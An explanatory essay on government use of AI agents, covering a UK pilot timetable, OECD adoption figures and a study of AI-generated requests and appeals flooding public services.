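In 2025 the British government announced a trial of AI agents that would help people deal with public services. Technology companies would build prototypes with government experts, starting with agents that give advice on jobs, apprenticeships and training. According to Windows Report's *UK Government Plans AI Agents for Public Services*, the trial was to last six to twelve months. If the agents proved safe and reliable, they could be available nationwide by the end of 2027, and using them would be optional.

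The timetable now looks tight. On 20 November 2026 the government announced that its engineers would work with Liverpool City Region to build AI tools to guide young people into jobs, apprenticeships and training (Cabinet Office, *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work*, 2026). This may be separate from the trial, though it covers the same subject. A twelve-month pilot starting in January 2027 would finish just as the national service was supposed to be available, leaving no time to act on the results. A six-month pilot would leave about half a year to act on them.

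Even a successful national launch would provide little evidence about unsupervised decisions. In the government's example, a person who moves house asks an agent to update their driving licence, register them with a doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. The agent does the person's side of the paperwork, while the licensing agency still decides whether to accept the change. But if the agent enters the wrong address and the agency's software accepts it automatically, the error takes effect before any official sees it.

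The UK's condition is better designed than a fixed quota, because the government can miss the date without breaking its promise. But the condition would be meaningful only if the government stated in advance how often an agent may give wrong advice or fill in a form incorrectly.

### What governments were already using

In the OECD's 2025 index, 27 of 36 member countries (75%) used AI in public services, compared with 22 of 33 (67%) in 2023. The share using it for internal work rose from 70% to 86%. Only 13 of the 36 used it in policymaking. Most of the evidence for the 2025 index dates from 2023 and 2024, before agents were widely available, so the index does not measure how many governments use them now.

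These are counts of countries, so a government with one chatbot counts as much as one with hundreds of systems. The OECD's examples also show how little "using AI" reveals about who decides:

- Iceland's chatbot, Askur, handles 90% of citizens' correspondence with the government's central portal.
- South Korea has a system that drafts requests for proposals from suppliers and has cut preparation time by 70%.
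- Brazil's Alice analysed nearly 191,000 public purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits.

Askur might reply to people without an official reading the reply, but a reply is not usually a binding decision. Alice selects purchases for auditors to examine.

Governments used generative AI mostly to assist staff. In 20 of the 36 countries, public servants used it for tasks such as drafting and searching, and in 15 they used it to produce reports or summaries to inform decisions. Thirteen countries used it to support the design and delivery of public services, most often in early stages such as user research or prototyping. The OECD describes this as a cautious approach that favours helping people over fully automating processes or decisions.

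Seventy-two percent of countries had not measured any impact of AI in government. Their systems may be useful, but they couldn't show it with their own results. A government that hasn't measured what its AI assistants achieve will find it hard to judge when an agent can work alone. Although 32 countries had some kind of AI training, only 13 offered staff training specifically on using AI in public services.

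Future surveys will probably report rapid growth in the use of AI agents, which could easily be mistaken for growth in unsupervised operation. For example, a tax office might receive a million returns a year and use fixed-rule software to settle 900,000 of them without an official. If the office then bought an AI agent to collect missing documents for the other 100,000, it would become an agency that uses AI agents, but the number of unsupervised decisions would stay the same.

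If the office instead gave all one million returns to an agent and had officers approve each result, its unsupervised decisions would fall from 900,000 to zero. The Swedish agencies, by contrast, automated most of their decisions in 2019 without any AI. A useful survey would record how many decisions took effect before a person saw them, what kind of system made them, and how many were adverse.

### When citizens have agents too

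People can also use AI to apply, complain and appeal, which could add cases faster than officials can review them. Most of these forecasts treat the number of cases as something governments control.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that puts a service under substantial strain. They count ordinary chatbots as agents if they can use tools such as web search. With help from language models, they searched 12 countries and considered 2,288 services. They kept 84 cases, from 11 countries, in which an official or a reputable outside source had attributed a change in demand to AI.

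Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. In Brazil, people submitted AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits.

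Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. In 87% of the cases, the cause was legally sophisticated text that was easy to produce, and people still did the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents flooding services by filling in web forms on their own.

The complexity of appeals matters as well as their number. In a hypothetical appeals office, officials receive 10,000 appeals a month and can handle 10,500 if each takes 20 minutes. If AI raises the number of appeals by 20%, to 12,000, the backlog will grow by 1,500 a month. If the number stays at 10,000 but longer letters raise the time per appeal to 30 minutes, the officials can handle only 7,000, and the backlog will grow by 3,000 a month. Limiting how many appeals each person may file would not reduce the time each appeal takes.

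Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, expects much larger increases. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Loosemore argues that many services stay affordable because they are so frustrating that eligible people give up. Loosemore asked an AI agent whether a house was in a fair council tax band compared with its neighbours. The agent found that the house was in a higher band and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there but believes it could have researched, written and submitted an appeal for about 12 pence. Public Digital might gain work from public bodies that worry about such increases, but the experiment is easy to repeat.

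The article also says that benefit appeals to the Department for Work and Pensions have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared. The timing suggests AI may have contributed, but changes in benefit rules, the economy or the number of refusals could also raise appeals. The same uncertainty applies to the increases that Schmitz and colleagues plotted. Some began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the researchers do not claim to have shown how much AI contributed to any of them.

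The study's selection method could lead it to count too many cases or too few. It includes only cases where somebody has blamed AI, and officials may blame AI for a backlog that has other causes. The study probably also misses some real cases, because officials can recognise AI most easily in long letters, and an application that an agent files through a structured form may look like any other.

There is better evidence that easier access increases demand in general. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. AI could plausibly have a larger effect, because it helps people understand the rules and gather evidence as well as submit the form.

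Schmitz and colleagues nevertheless think the strain has been moderate so far and do not expect it to severely threaten governments' operations. Officials can add fees, identity checks or limits on submissions, and such measures have worked before. Loosemore expects that adding more hurdles will start an arms race that both sides lose. Schmitz and colleagues worry more about whom these measures deter than about whether they work, because fees and in-person appointments mostly put off people who are poor or less able to use digital services.

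Governments also responded with AI of their own in 21 of the 84 cases, nearly always using it for one step, such as sorting public comments or spotting fake certificates. An overloaded office might go further and stop reviewing some of the system's decisions before they take effect. The system would then make those decisions unsupervised because officials had run out of time, whether or not anyone had measured its errors.

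AI agents working for citizens could also make unsupervised decisions safer. Rosa Hale did not know that the council had misread her pension letter, and the overpayment grew for a year. An agent could have compared the letter with the award in the first week and drafted a correction for her to send. Britain's rules depend on people noticing and challenging wrong decisions, so they would work better if everyone had such an agent, provided the council still had an official with time to review the challenges.
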